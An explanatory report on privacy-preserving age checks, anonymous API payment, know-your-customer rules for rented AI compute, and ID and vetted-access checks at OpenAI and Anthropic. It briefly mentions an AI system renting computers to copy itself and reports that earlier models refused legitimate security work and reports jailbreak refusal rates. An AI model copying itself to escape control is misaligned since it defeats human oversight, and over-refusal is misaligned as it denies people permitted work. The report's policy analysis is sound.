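An issuer signs a proof with its secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody else can forge it, and any change to the proof makes the signature invalid. The signature is a long string of bytes, and in practice no two are alike.

This creates a privacy problem even if the proof contains no name. Suppose Ana shows a proof with the same signature to a pornography site and a gambling site. If the sites compare records, they can tell that the same person visited both. If she used her real name at the gambling site, the pornography site can learn it too.

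Single-use proofs largely prevent this. Each of the 30 proofs has a different signature, and the app deletes each one after showing it. Issuers also give the whole batch the same time of day, because precise timestamps could show which proofs belong together. But 30 proofs over three months allows only one every three days. People who need more must enrol again or have a site save the result in an account, which lets that site link their visits anyway.

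Single-use proofs don't protect Ana from the issuer, which created all 30 signatures and knows who received them. If the issuer kept copies, a site could ask it who received "9c41". *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) notes that cooperation with the issuer "trivially breaks unlinkability". The Commission tells issuers in its rules not to keep such records, but Ana can't confirm that they comply.

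### How a zero-knowledge proof hides the signature

A zero-knowledge proof lets Ana's phone show that it holds a valid signed proof without sending the signature. The phone runs a fixed calculation, with the signed proof as a private input. The result is "true" only if four conditions hold:

- an approved issuer's public key confirms the signature
- the signed proof states that the holder is over 18
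- the phone has the secret device key that belongs to that proof
- the proof hasn't expired

The phone then sends the site mathematical evidence that the calculation came out true. The site can check this evidence but can't recover the signature from it. The phone uses fresh random values to create new evidence for every visit, so the evidence from two visits doesn't match. The issuer's copies of the original signatures can't be matched to a visit either, because the site never received a signature. The evidence also includes a random number that the site chose for that visit, so nobody can record the evidence and reuse it elsewhere.

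In the EU design, websites never contact the issuer, so EFF's objection in a 2026 article that an issuer "could track every time that credential is used" doesn't fit. A narrower version of the objection holds because some phones can't produce zero-knowledge proofs, so sites must also accept an ordinary signed proof. An issuer that secretly kept copies of these proofs, perhaps under government pressure, could identify a visitor with the site's help. The ordinary proof also shows who issued it, which usually reveals the user's country.

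Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof hides only the age check. A site can still recognise people by their login, cookies or IP address.

### A late rollout and early security flaws

The European Commission published the app's first designs in July 2025 and presented a version ready for countries to adapt on 15 April 2026, according to *The EU approach to age verification*. Two weeks later, the European Commission (2026) urged member states to roll it out quickly. The specifications originally listed zero-knowledge proofs as experimental. In August the Commission made them the standard method, with ordinary signed proofs as a fallback, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*.

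France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the system in their national wallets. *Commission study puts the median cost of an age check* (Rijo, 2026) reported that few member states offered the app as of November. *EU digital wallet* (Euronews, 2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the 24 December 2026 deadline for the full wallet. In December a Latvian official said practically no country would be ready (*EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, Daily Baltic, 2026).

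Within hours of the April launch, the security researcher Paul Moore showed that the app left sensitive data poorly protected on the phone, according to heise online's *EU age verification app*. EFF describes another demonstration in which the app kept accepting the same proof of age without a fresh check. EFF also found that zero-knowledge proofs worked only in a demo version that most people couldn't get.

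These were flaws in the app's code, not in the cryptography, so developers can fix them. But each country or company builds its own version and could make similar mistakes. None of the 24 threats in the threat model has a rating above "medium", but most of the ratings apply only if whoever deploys the app has completed a long list of security work. They are therefore of little use for judging how safe any particular national app will be.

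Some critics think better code wouldn't help much. In TechRadar's *The EU’s age verification app has a privacy problem*, Moore said "the concept simply doesn't work". The cryptographer Bart Preneel called the objections "much more fundamental than a bug in an app". More than 400 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that age checks would do more harm than good even if they protected privacy. The Commission concedes that people can get around the checks, for example with a VPN, but compares them to age limits on alcohol sales in shops, which are useful but imperfect.

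### One account per person without a name

The EU app can't tell a website whether a visitor already has an account, because its proofs deliberately contain no identifier. A different design could add one that works only at a single site. The phone would hold a long random secret, k, and calculate a tag for each service:

n = H(k, service, period)

H is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can work backwards from the output to k. Changing any input gives an unrelated output.

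Suppose that in January 2027 Ana joins a forum that uses three-month periods. Her phone calculates a tag that begins "b71e" and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof that the tag was calculated from her registered secret, the forum's name and the current period.

1. The forum has no account with the tag b71e, so it lets her join.
2. In February she tries to open a second account with a new email address. Her phone can produce only b71e, and the forum refuses.
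3. In March the forum bans her and blocks b71e. She can't return under a new username.
4. She joins a dating site, where her tag is "04c9". The two sites can't tell that both tags belong to her.
5. In April the forum's period changes and her tag becomes "5d20". The forum can't connect it to the old one, so the ban has lapsed.

The forum must also ask existing members for a new tag each period. Otherwise Ana could keep an old account and open another every three months. Longer periods make bans last longer, but they let the forum connect more of a person's activity there.

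*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes a way to make bans last without a permanent tag. Users prove, in zero knowledge, that they are on a list of valid members and not on a list of blocked ones, without revealing which entry is theirs. But the list's operator can't block someone without knowing their entry, and a forum that has seen only a tag can't identify it.

The tag works only if the issuer registers one secret per person, because otherwise Ana could make up a new one whenever she wanted a new account. The issuer must also register the secret without seeing it, because anyone who knew k could calculate Ana's tag at every site. The limit of one secret per person causes a problem when a phone is lost. If the issuer lets Ana register a new secret, she can escape a ban by claiming to have lost her phone, but if it refuses, an honest user who loses a phone also loses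 access until the next period.

| What the site receives | Can it recognise a returning user? | Can two sites match their users? | Can the issuer help name the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same signed proof each time | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it kept copies |
| A new signed proof each time | No | No | Yes, if it kept copies |
| A zero-knowledge proof | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof with a tag | Yes, within the period | No | No, if it never saw k |

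South Korea's "connecting information" gives each person the same code everywhere, so companies can use it to match their customers. Including the service's name when calculating the code prevents that.

### Could AI companies use such proofs?

*Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a similar system to limit large-scale deception by AI. An issuer gives each real person one credential, and websites can cap how many verified accounts each credential supports. The limit applies per issuer, so if a model API accepted credentials from five issuers and allowed one account for each, one person could open five accounts. That would still be far fewer than the hundreds that someone with enough email addresses might create.

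Payment is harder to make anonymous because a credit card reveals a name. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (2024) solves this with blind signatures, which let a company sign a ticket without seeing its serial number. A customer logs in, obtains signed tickets, logs out and later sends a ticket with each request. The company knows who its customers are and can confirm that it signed the ticket, but it can't tell which customer sent the request.

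*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, also removes the customer's name from payment. A user deposits cryptocurrency and proves with each request that enough money remains. For example, a $100 deposit covers at least 500 requests if each costs at most 20 cents.

Each request uses a numbered ticket, and anyone who uses the same ticket for two different requests reveals their secret. The phone or computer turns each request into a number, x, and sends y = k + a × x, where k is the user's secret and a is a hidden number specific to that ticket. One pair of x and y reveals nothing useful, but two pairs from the same ticket are two points on a line, which is enough to calculate k. If the pairs are (2, 13) and (5, 22), then a is 9 ÷ 3 = 3, and k is 13 − 6 = 7. Real systems use the same principle with enormous numbers. Anyone who calculates k can claim the cheater's deposit.

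A second deposit covers misuse, such as asking for help building a weapon. The company can destroy this deposit if a user breaks its rules, but it can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. Losing the deposit works like a fine, and someone rich or determined enough could make another deposit and try again. Combining the deposit with a personhood credential would make a ban more effective.

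Anonymity also makes some misuse harder to detect. Someone planning an attack might ask 20 questions that each look harmless, and a company that can't link them can't see the pattern. A per-service tag would be a reasonable compromise, because the company could examine everything one customer asked in a month without knowing who they were. Even then, users might not stay anonymous for long. Commenters on Crapis and Buterin's proposal pointed out that prompts can reveal who wrote them, and that response times and lengths can help a company link requests from the same person.

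None of these designs can replace a legal name where the law requires one. To screen customers against a sanctions list, a company compares details such as names and dates of birth, and must then work out whether a match is the listed person or someone with the same name. An issuer could do this screening and sign a statement that the customer matched no one on the list that day. But sanctions lists change, and the company would have to trust the issuer's work. A regulator might also require the company to hold the customer's details itself, as US banks must.

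Tracing a suspect conflicts more fundamentally with these designs, because they work by making it impossible to link a request to a name. A designer could attach to each request an encrypted copy of the user's name that a third party could decrypt under a court order. Users would then have to trust that party and the courts not to reveal names improperly.

### Approved phones, borrowed proofs and new uses

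The age app makes access to websites depend partly on Apple and Google. Issuers must confirm that a request comes from a genuine copy of an approved app, and the threat model lists the two companies' integrity checks as examples. Under the threat model, developers should also detect phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Someone who installs an alternative operating system for privacy might therefore be unable to use an app meant to protect privacy. The Commission chose to allow older phones that lack secure hardware, although proofs are easier to copy from them.

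People without a passport or electronic ID face a different barrier. The specifications call for alternatives such as help in person, but each country decides which to offer. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that systems built on central authorities risk excluding people and creating new points of control. For example, an issuer could refuse to renew someone's proofs, which expire after three months. That person could go to another issuer only if it accepted the documents they had.

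An adult can also lend proofs to a child. The app's default method checks that the phone and the browser are close together, which stops an adult from approving requests for strangers far away. It doesn't stop a parent in the same room, or an adult who enrols on a teenager's phone and leaves behind 30 valid proofs. The Commission considered matching the user's face at every check but rejected this as too invasive. The main defence is to limit how often one person can enrol. A per-service tag would help, because everyone using the same adult's secret would have the same tag at a given site. But it would also let the site recognise returning visitors, which the EU app avoids.

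Cheap, private checks may also encourage governments to require more of them. The Commission promotes the app for other age limits, such as 13 or 65, and for uses such as buying alcohol or claiming retirement discounts. Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would extend age checks to social media, app stores, games and AI services. The EU also plans to use the app to keep under-13s off social media, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). Teenagers would then need to prove their age, though many have no identity card.

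The age app limits what each new check can reveal, because its proofs must contain only age. The Commission wants the wallet to become the long-term system for age checks, but it has no such limit. Digital rights groups told Euronews that the wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track (*One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026). A site that connects to the wallet to check ages could also use it to ask for a name, so users' privacy will depend much more on how strictly governments control what registered sites may request.

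## Identifying the customers who rent computing power

A government that wants to know who is training advanced AI needs names, so it can't rely on a check like the EU's age app, which keeps a visitor's name from the website. Most developers don't own enough chips to train a large model, so they rent them from compute providers, which could check who their customers are. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required data centres abroad that use advanced American chips to investigate whether their customers belong to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Earlier proposals would have identified far more people, but most never took effect.

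### From hackers' servers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, to address hacking rather than AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign hackers were renting servers from US cloud companies and quickly moving to new ones after an attack. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no record of their customers' identities, which left investigators with little to subpoena.

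The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies would have to keep:

- the customer's name and address
- how they pay, including card or account numbers
- their email address and phone number
- the IP addresses they use to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit

The order covers free trials as well as paid accounts and sets no minimum amount of computing power, so it could apply to a student in Brazil who rents a tiny server for a personal website. Officially it concerns only foreigners, but a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would face some questions too.

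Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Companies said they had no standard set of data for new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Although the department had not yet drafted a rule for cloud companies, many commenters also wanted the rules to cover another industry by giving law enforcement access to the records of companies that register domain names. Those records had become harder to obtain under EU privacy law.

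Egan and Heim (2023) adapted the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that compute providers verify only customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model, a highly capable model that could have dangerous abilities. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

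The threshold would be a total number of operations, which providers can work out from a customer's bill because they charge by the chip-hour and know how fast each chip is. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, that comes to about 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

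Egan and Heim limited their scheme to the development of AI, but they mentioned several ways to extend it. Governments might later monitor the computing power used to run models, or the chips that large technology companies use internally. Identity checks might also stop an AI system from renting computers to copy itself. These suggestions were made too openly to count as function creep in Koops's sense, but they show that even people who favour a narrow scheme can easily think of more uses for it.

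In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added AI to the planned cloud rules, and in January 2024 Commerce published a proposal based on that order and an earlier one. US cloud companies would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and make foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with hacking, and name the customer. Commerce would decide which technical features defined such a model and update the definition.

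Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the duties concerning resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the part about hacking.

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that would have made operators of very large computing clusters identify American customers as well as foreign ones. The requirement would have applied to customers who rented enough computing power to train a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

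### Why renting a chip didn't count as an export

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates the movement of goods and code, and logging in to a distant computer doesn't move either. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

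In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled chips. The Senate had not voted on its version by the summer, according to Gear Live.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added customer checks to the rules on chip sales. From January, it required companies that receive certain chips in China to check their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Quartz (2026) reported that in May the bureau said its licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever the chips are going. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but it could still rent them from someone else.

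### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that gap in November without waiting for the Senate. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the bureau used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment period. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies. By contrast, regulators proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule for banks in December 1998 and withdrew it the following March after receiving a great many hostile comments.

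The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the company involved knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain corporate customers. The rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

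AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Strictly speaking, the rule still requires a licence for the chips, and remote access is the use that triggers the requirement. This lets BIS keep much of its older position on the cloud. But a data centre that buys chips first and finds Chinese customers later also needs a licence, for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

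The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

H100: about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 scores around 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the chips between two linked buildings.

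Few individuals could afford this much computing power. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H100s running all year would cost about $17 million. Someone who rents a standard server with eight H100s uses only about 1% of the threshold.

The rule also doesn't seem to apply to individuals who rent in their own names, because the licence test depends on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese engineer at a French company would not trigger it, whereas the June 2026 order on two Claude models depended on users' nationality. Individuals can still be checked as owners. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This is closer to the rule that makes US banks identify the people behind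 a business than to a passport check on every user.

Under US export law, a provider can't protect itself by not asking about its customers. The law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. California's first chatbot law, by contrast, gave companies a reason not to ask users' ages, since some of its duties applied only if a company knew that a user was a minor.

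Much depends on whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. The bureau's text refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and suggests that data centres consider separating the chips that serve these customers from the rest. If the limit applies to the total, ten Chinese companies with 80 H100s each would exceed it, and the data centre would need to know who owned customers far below the threshold. Adding up cash transactions has had a similar effect at the large US bank that identifies anyone who hands over $500.

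The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Data centres that already served the listed companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from that requirement if monthly reports are filed, as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

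| Scheme | Whom the provider must identify | Amount of computing power that triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal | Foreign customers, including those of resellers | None for identity checks; training a large AI model for reports | No final rule appears to have followed |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Any customer over the threshold | A total number of operations, which the government would review | Research proposal |
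| California's SB 1047 | Any customer over the threshold | Enough to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Section 744.24 | Companies with headquarters in the listed countries, and their subsidiaries | 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s | In force |

### Whether a high threshold would last

A threshold of 760 chips exempts almost everyone, but lowering it would affect more people. Thresholds based on the size of a training run already look too high to cover every frontier model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

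A rule that used SB 1047's figure could therefore miss a developer who rented only enough computing power for one such model. It would probably still catch Anthropic, which also needs computing power for many experiments and for serving its customers. A small group that copies methods others have worked out would be harder to catch, and officials know the least about such groups.

Suppose the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for today's training run but about 14 months for the later one. To keep track of the same capabilities, officials would have to cut a threshold based on operations to about a ninth of its original level. Egan and Heim expected this problem and recommended that the government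 reassess the threshold periodically.

The new threshold is less than half the limit in an exception to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but this isn't good evidence that BIS has become stricter, because the exception was for chips that a recipient would own and the new threshold is for chips that a customer rents. The exception, meant for small amounts, would have let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

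A threshold can also cover more people without anyone lowering it. Inflation did this to the $10,000 limit for cash reports, and cheaper computing would do the same to a threshold fixed in TPP. If rental prices halved every two years, the $17 million bill for 760 H100s would fall to about $4 million in four years, which many more companies could afford.

Still, the threshold would have to fall about a hundredfold to cover someone who rents a single eight-chip server. Officials who care about training have little reason to lower it that much. Few customers rent hundreds of chips for months, and providers can find them in billing records they already keep, without asking everyone else for ID. Banks can't narrow their checks this way, because a small account can be useful to a money launderer.

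This argument depends heavily on what the check is for. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a threshold would have made little sense in the 2021 order. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, and many open-weight models fit on an eight-chip server. If officials decided the main danger was people using such models for cyberattacks, a threshold of 760 chips would be nearly useless. BIS already mentions both training and running advanced models among its reasons for the new rule. I think a change of purpose threatens the threshold more than better training methods do, because it could bring ordinary customers into the scheme all at once.

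Customers may also divide their work between providers to stay under the limit, much as people split cash deposits. A training run is much harder to divide than a set of small, independent jobs, because its chips must constantly exchange data and connections between companies are slow. Egan and Heim wanted providers to work together to prevent evasion, and asked the government to explain how competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law. Sharing would help providers find customers who split their orders, but it would also give more companies access to customers' records.

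### What customer checks could achieve

The strongest argument for customer checks comes from export controls. Once a chip reaches China, the United States can't take it back or control what its owner does with it, but a cloud provider can cut off a rental customer at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers and preferred limits on the heaviest users. They also thought a ban would reduce American companies' market share and encourage China to rely on its own technology.

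SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud deals that companies have delayed or cancelled since the new rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. These figures don't show how much of the computing power would have gone to Chinese companies. Some of the delays may come from lawful businesses that are waiting for licences or don't yet understand the rule.

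SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is equivalent to about a million H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Customer checks in Malaysia don't affect chips already in China. SemiAnalysis says Chinese labs may respond by training models at home and running them abroad.

Customer records could also give governments early warning. Egan and Heim argued that compute providers could show officials who was developing frontier models and alert them to sudden advances. Officials already know the biggest labs, so the main benefit would be finding developers they haven't heard of. As training a model takes less computing power, there may be more of these developers, but they will also be harder to tell apart from ordinary customers.

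The third use is tracing people after an attack, which was the original purpose of the 2021 order. A verified name would give investigators a lead even if the hacker had abandoned the server, though it would be less useful if the hacker had signed up with a stolen identity. Some commenters told Commerce in 2021 that hackers would get around the checks in ways like this. The department has never put its proposal into practice, so there are no results to show whether they were right.

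### Cost, evasion and privacy

Most of the companies and groups that commented in 2021 expected identity checks to burden cloud providers, and some feared that the order's powers to block accounts would drive customers to foreign competitors. Losing customers this way is a serious problem for a rule that binds only American companies and their resellers. The November rule's limits on remote access largely avoid it because they apply to the chips wherever they are, so Malaysian and American companies both need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia that use Nvidia hardware. American companies even have one advantage, because they are exempt from the separate licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia. Customers could still switch to providers with Chinese chips, but how much they would lose by switching depends on how far those chips lag behind.

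The objection that bad customers will hide behind respectable ones is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that sellers will struggle to verify how customers in China use their chips, because shell companies can conceal the real user and buyers can redirect chips after import. Large orders should be easier to investigate, since a provider has only a few of them and can ask for ownership records and contracts. But US officials suspect even a large buyer, the Singapore company Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia knew who its customer was, but an identity check at the time of sale can't establish who uses the chips afterwards.

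Egan and Heim responded to privacy concerns by arguing that providers already know how much computing power each customer uses, so controls on the heaviest users would require no sacrifice of privacy. Providers do have this usage data, but a duty to verify a customer's identity creates a new record if the provider knows only an email address and a card number.

Investigators could obtain much of that record without a warrant. Since 1986, US law has generally let them use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times from a company that provides remote computing. The 2021 order lists almost the same details, so it would ensure that cloud companies had verified the information investigators could already request. The records would help to catch hackers, but they would also cover people who rent servers to publish anonymously or to run private messaging for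 activists.

Breaches are another risk, as they were for Discord's ID photos. EFF's complaint that users can't confirm a company has deleted their data also applies to cloud accounts. A company that rents 760 chips has little personal privacy to lose, apart from that of its owners. The 2021 order would reduce the privacy of the student with a tiny server more than the November rule does, even though that server couldn't train a frontier model.

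## Government ID checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

The November rule on AI chips concerns companies that rent hundreds of them. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for identity documents from much smaller customers, including solo developers and people who pay a monthly fee for a chatbot. OpenAI started in April 2025 and Anthropic a year later. Neither company has said that a law required it to start. The US proposal that came closest to requiring such checks covered only foreign customers of cloud companies, and it never took effect.

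### How OpenAI verifies organisations

OpenAI treats every customer of its model API as an "organization", even a single programmer. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization status, which developers need to use some of its newest models. To get it, someone from the organization shows a government ID and takes a selfie through Persona. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025).

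OpenAI soon applied the requirement to important models. It sorts API customers into five usage tiers, mostly by how much they have spent. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, unverified customers in the lower three tiers couldn't use the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Those in the top two could, but couldn't stream summaries of the models' reasoning. OpenAI also required verification for the image model gpt-image-1.

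So a long record of payments could partly replace an ID. The restriction on reasoning summaries may also have a second purpose, because a model's written reasoning is valuable to anyone training a rival model. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* connected the new check with an earlier investigation into data extraction by a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. OpenAI itself mentioned only unsafe use.

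At first, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations wouldn't qualify, Singh reported in Business Standard. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, revised in autumn 2026, sets a stricter limit. It allows each person to verify "only one account or organization" and no longer mentions 90 days. A freelancer who set up accounts for two clients could once have verified both within four months, but would now need someone else's ID for the second.

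The same page covers "products, features, models, or programs", so the check no longer applies only to advanced API models. OpenAI may also ask a company for its tax or registration number and how it intends to use the technology. Advertisers must verify their business but not a person's identity. More customers now face a check, which is function creep in the ordinary sense, but it is a weak example in Koops's sense because the purpose doesn't seem to have changed in kind.

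Some developers had trouble getting access through OpenAI's ID check. In *My API key test Null because I can't validate org*, damiandeforge's session had apparently timed out, but OpenAI's support team said in 2025 that it didn't support retries. The problem later went away without an explanation. In *Unable to verify organization*, a solo developer in the second-highest tier reported that OpenAI had declined both the verification and a refund. Another user in that thread had tried three different IDs. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* describes a user who passed Persona's check but was still refused access by OpenAI.

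People come to a support forum when something has gone wrong, so these complaints don't show how often verification fails. They are consistent with OpenAI's current rules, which don't let staff override a result or give further details about a decision. OpenAI now says it will tell users if they can retry or appeal. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, which limits the damage considerably.

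### What triggers a check on Claude

Anthropic asks for much the same things and also runs its check through Persona. The main difference is that developers usually start OpenAI's check themselves when they want a new model, whereas Anthropic can ask someone who has been using Claude for months to verify their identity.

When Anthropic's new privacy policy attracted attention in June 2026, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on X that the change applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Red Sky Alliance's *Your Papers, Please*, a repost of TechCrunch's report, adds that a spokesperson wouldn't say how many users that meant. The change was meant to let these users appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). But the triggers listed on the help page, such as routine integrity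 checks, weren't limited to flagged accounts.

Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a user's comparison of the help page on those two dates, helps explain the mismatch. The only substantive change was to the instructions for appeals. Shihipar was therefore right that the June revision concerned appeals, but Anthropic kept the broad triggers that had been there since April. The narrow description may well match what Anthropic was doing at the time, but it doesn't limit what the company can do later.

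The privacy policy is the only step here that the law required, in a sense. Privacy laws in the EU and California make companies disclose what personal data they collect, so Anthropic had to publish something like it once it had decided to collect IDs and face templates. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, a month before it took effect, according to PPC Land. Anthropic lists legal obligations among its reasons for the checks but doesn't name any. The checks began two months before the US government's June order on foreign users, so that order can't be why Anthropic introduced them.

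Someone whose photo is blurry gets several attempts and can then ask Anthropic for help through a form. This is more lenient than OpenAI's process in 2025, but a Claude user has more to lose, because Anthropic lists four reasons it may ban an account after verification: repeated violations of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms, opening the account from an unsupported location, and being under 18. A passport shows the user's date of birth but not how they have used Claude.

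Anthropic also describes the purpose of the data in several ways on the same page. It first promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is and "not for any other purposes". Further down, it says it also uses the data to meet its "legal and safety obligations" and lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. These uses are all fairly ordinary, but a user who wants to object to a new use can't tell which promise applies.

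### Stronger models for vetted users

Both companies also run a different kind of check for organisations that want a model with fewer restrictions. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and offered users in the top tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that is less likely to refuse requests to help find and analyse security flaws. Digital Today describes this as a change of strategy, from restricting what a model does to verifying who uses its most sensitive functions. Security companies had complained that earlier models refused legitimate work because it looked like hacking.

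OpenAI went further with Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber functions and planned to extend access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them.

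Ordinary subscribers and API developers were due to get a more restricted version of Astra within days of its launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters for requests that get past Astra's own training. It also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, but doesn't explain how it rates accounts or whether showing an ID improves the rating.

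Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

| Check | Who faces it | What a failed applicant or user loses |
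|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Developers who want certain models or features | The new model or feature; existing access continues |
| OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity | Defenders who apply | The less restricted functions |
| Access to Claude Mythos | Cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply | Mythos; Fable is still available |
| Claude's identity checks | Users whom Anthropic selects | Possibly the whole account |

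A passport and matching selfie can show that a customer is Jane Smith, but not whether she protects a hospital's network or attacks it. Vetting her employer can help establish that, because the AI company can ask what the employer does, what it needs the model for and who will be responsible for any misuse. The AI company needs to do this only for the small number of customers who want the dangerous functions.

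If the general version of a model reliably refuses to help with serious attacks, the company has less need to know who is using it, which is a good reason to prefer vetted tiers to ID checks on everyone. But the tiers give the company a lot of power, and outsiders can't judge its choices when it keeps the list of testers secret. OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it is selling access as well as limiting it. It concedes that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate defensive work. A volunteer who maintains widely used software could have as good a reason for access as a large security firm, but much less paperwork to prove it.

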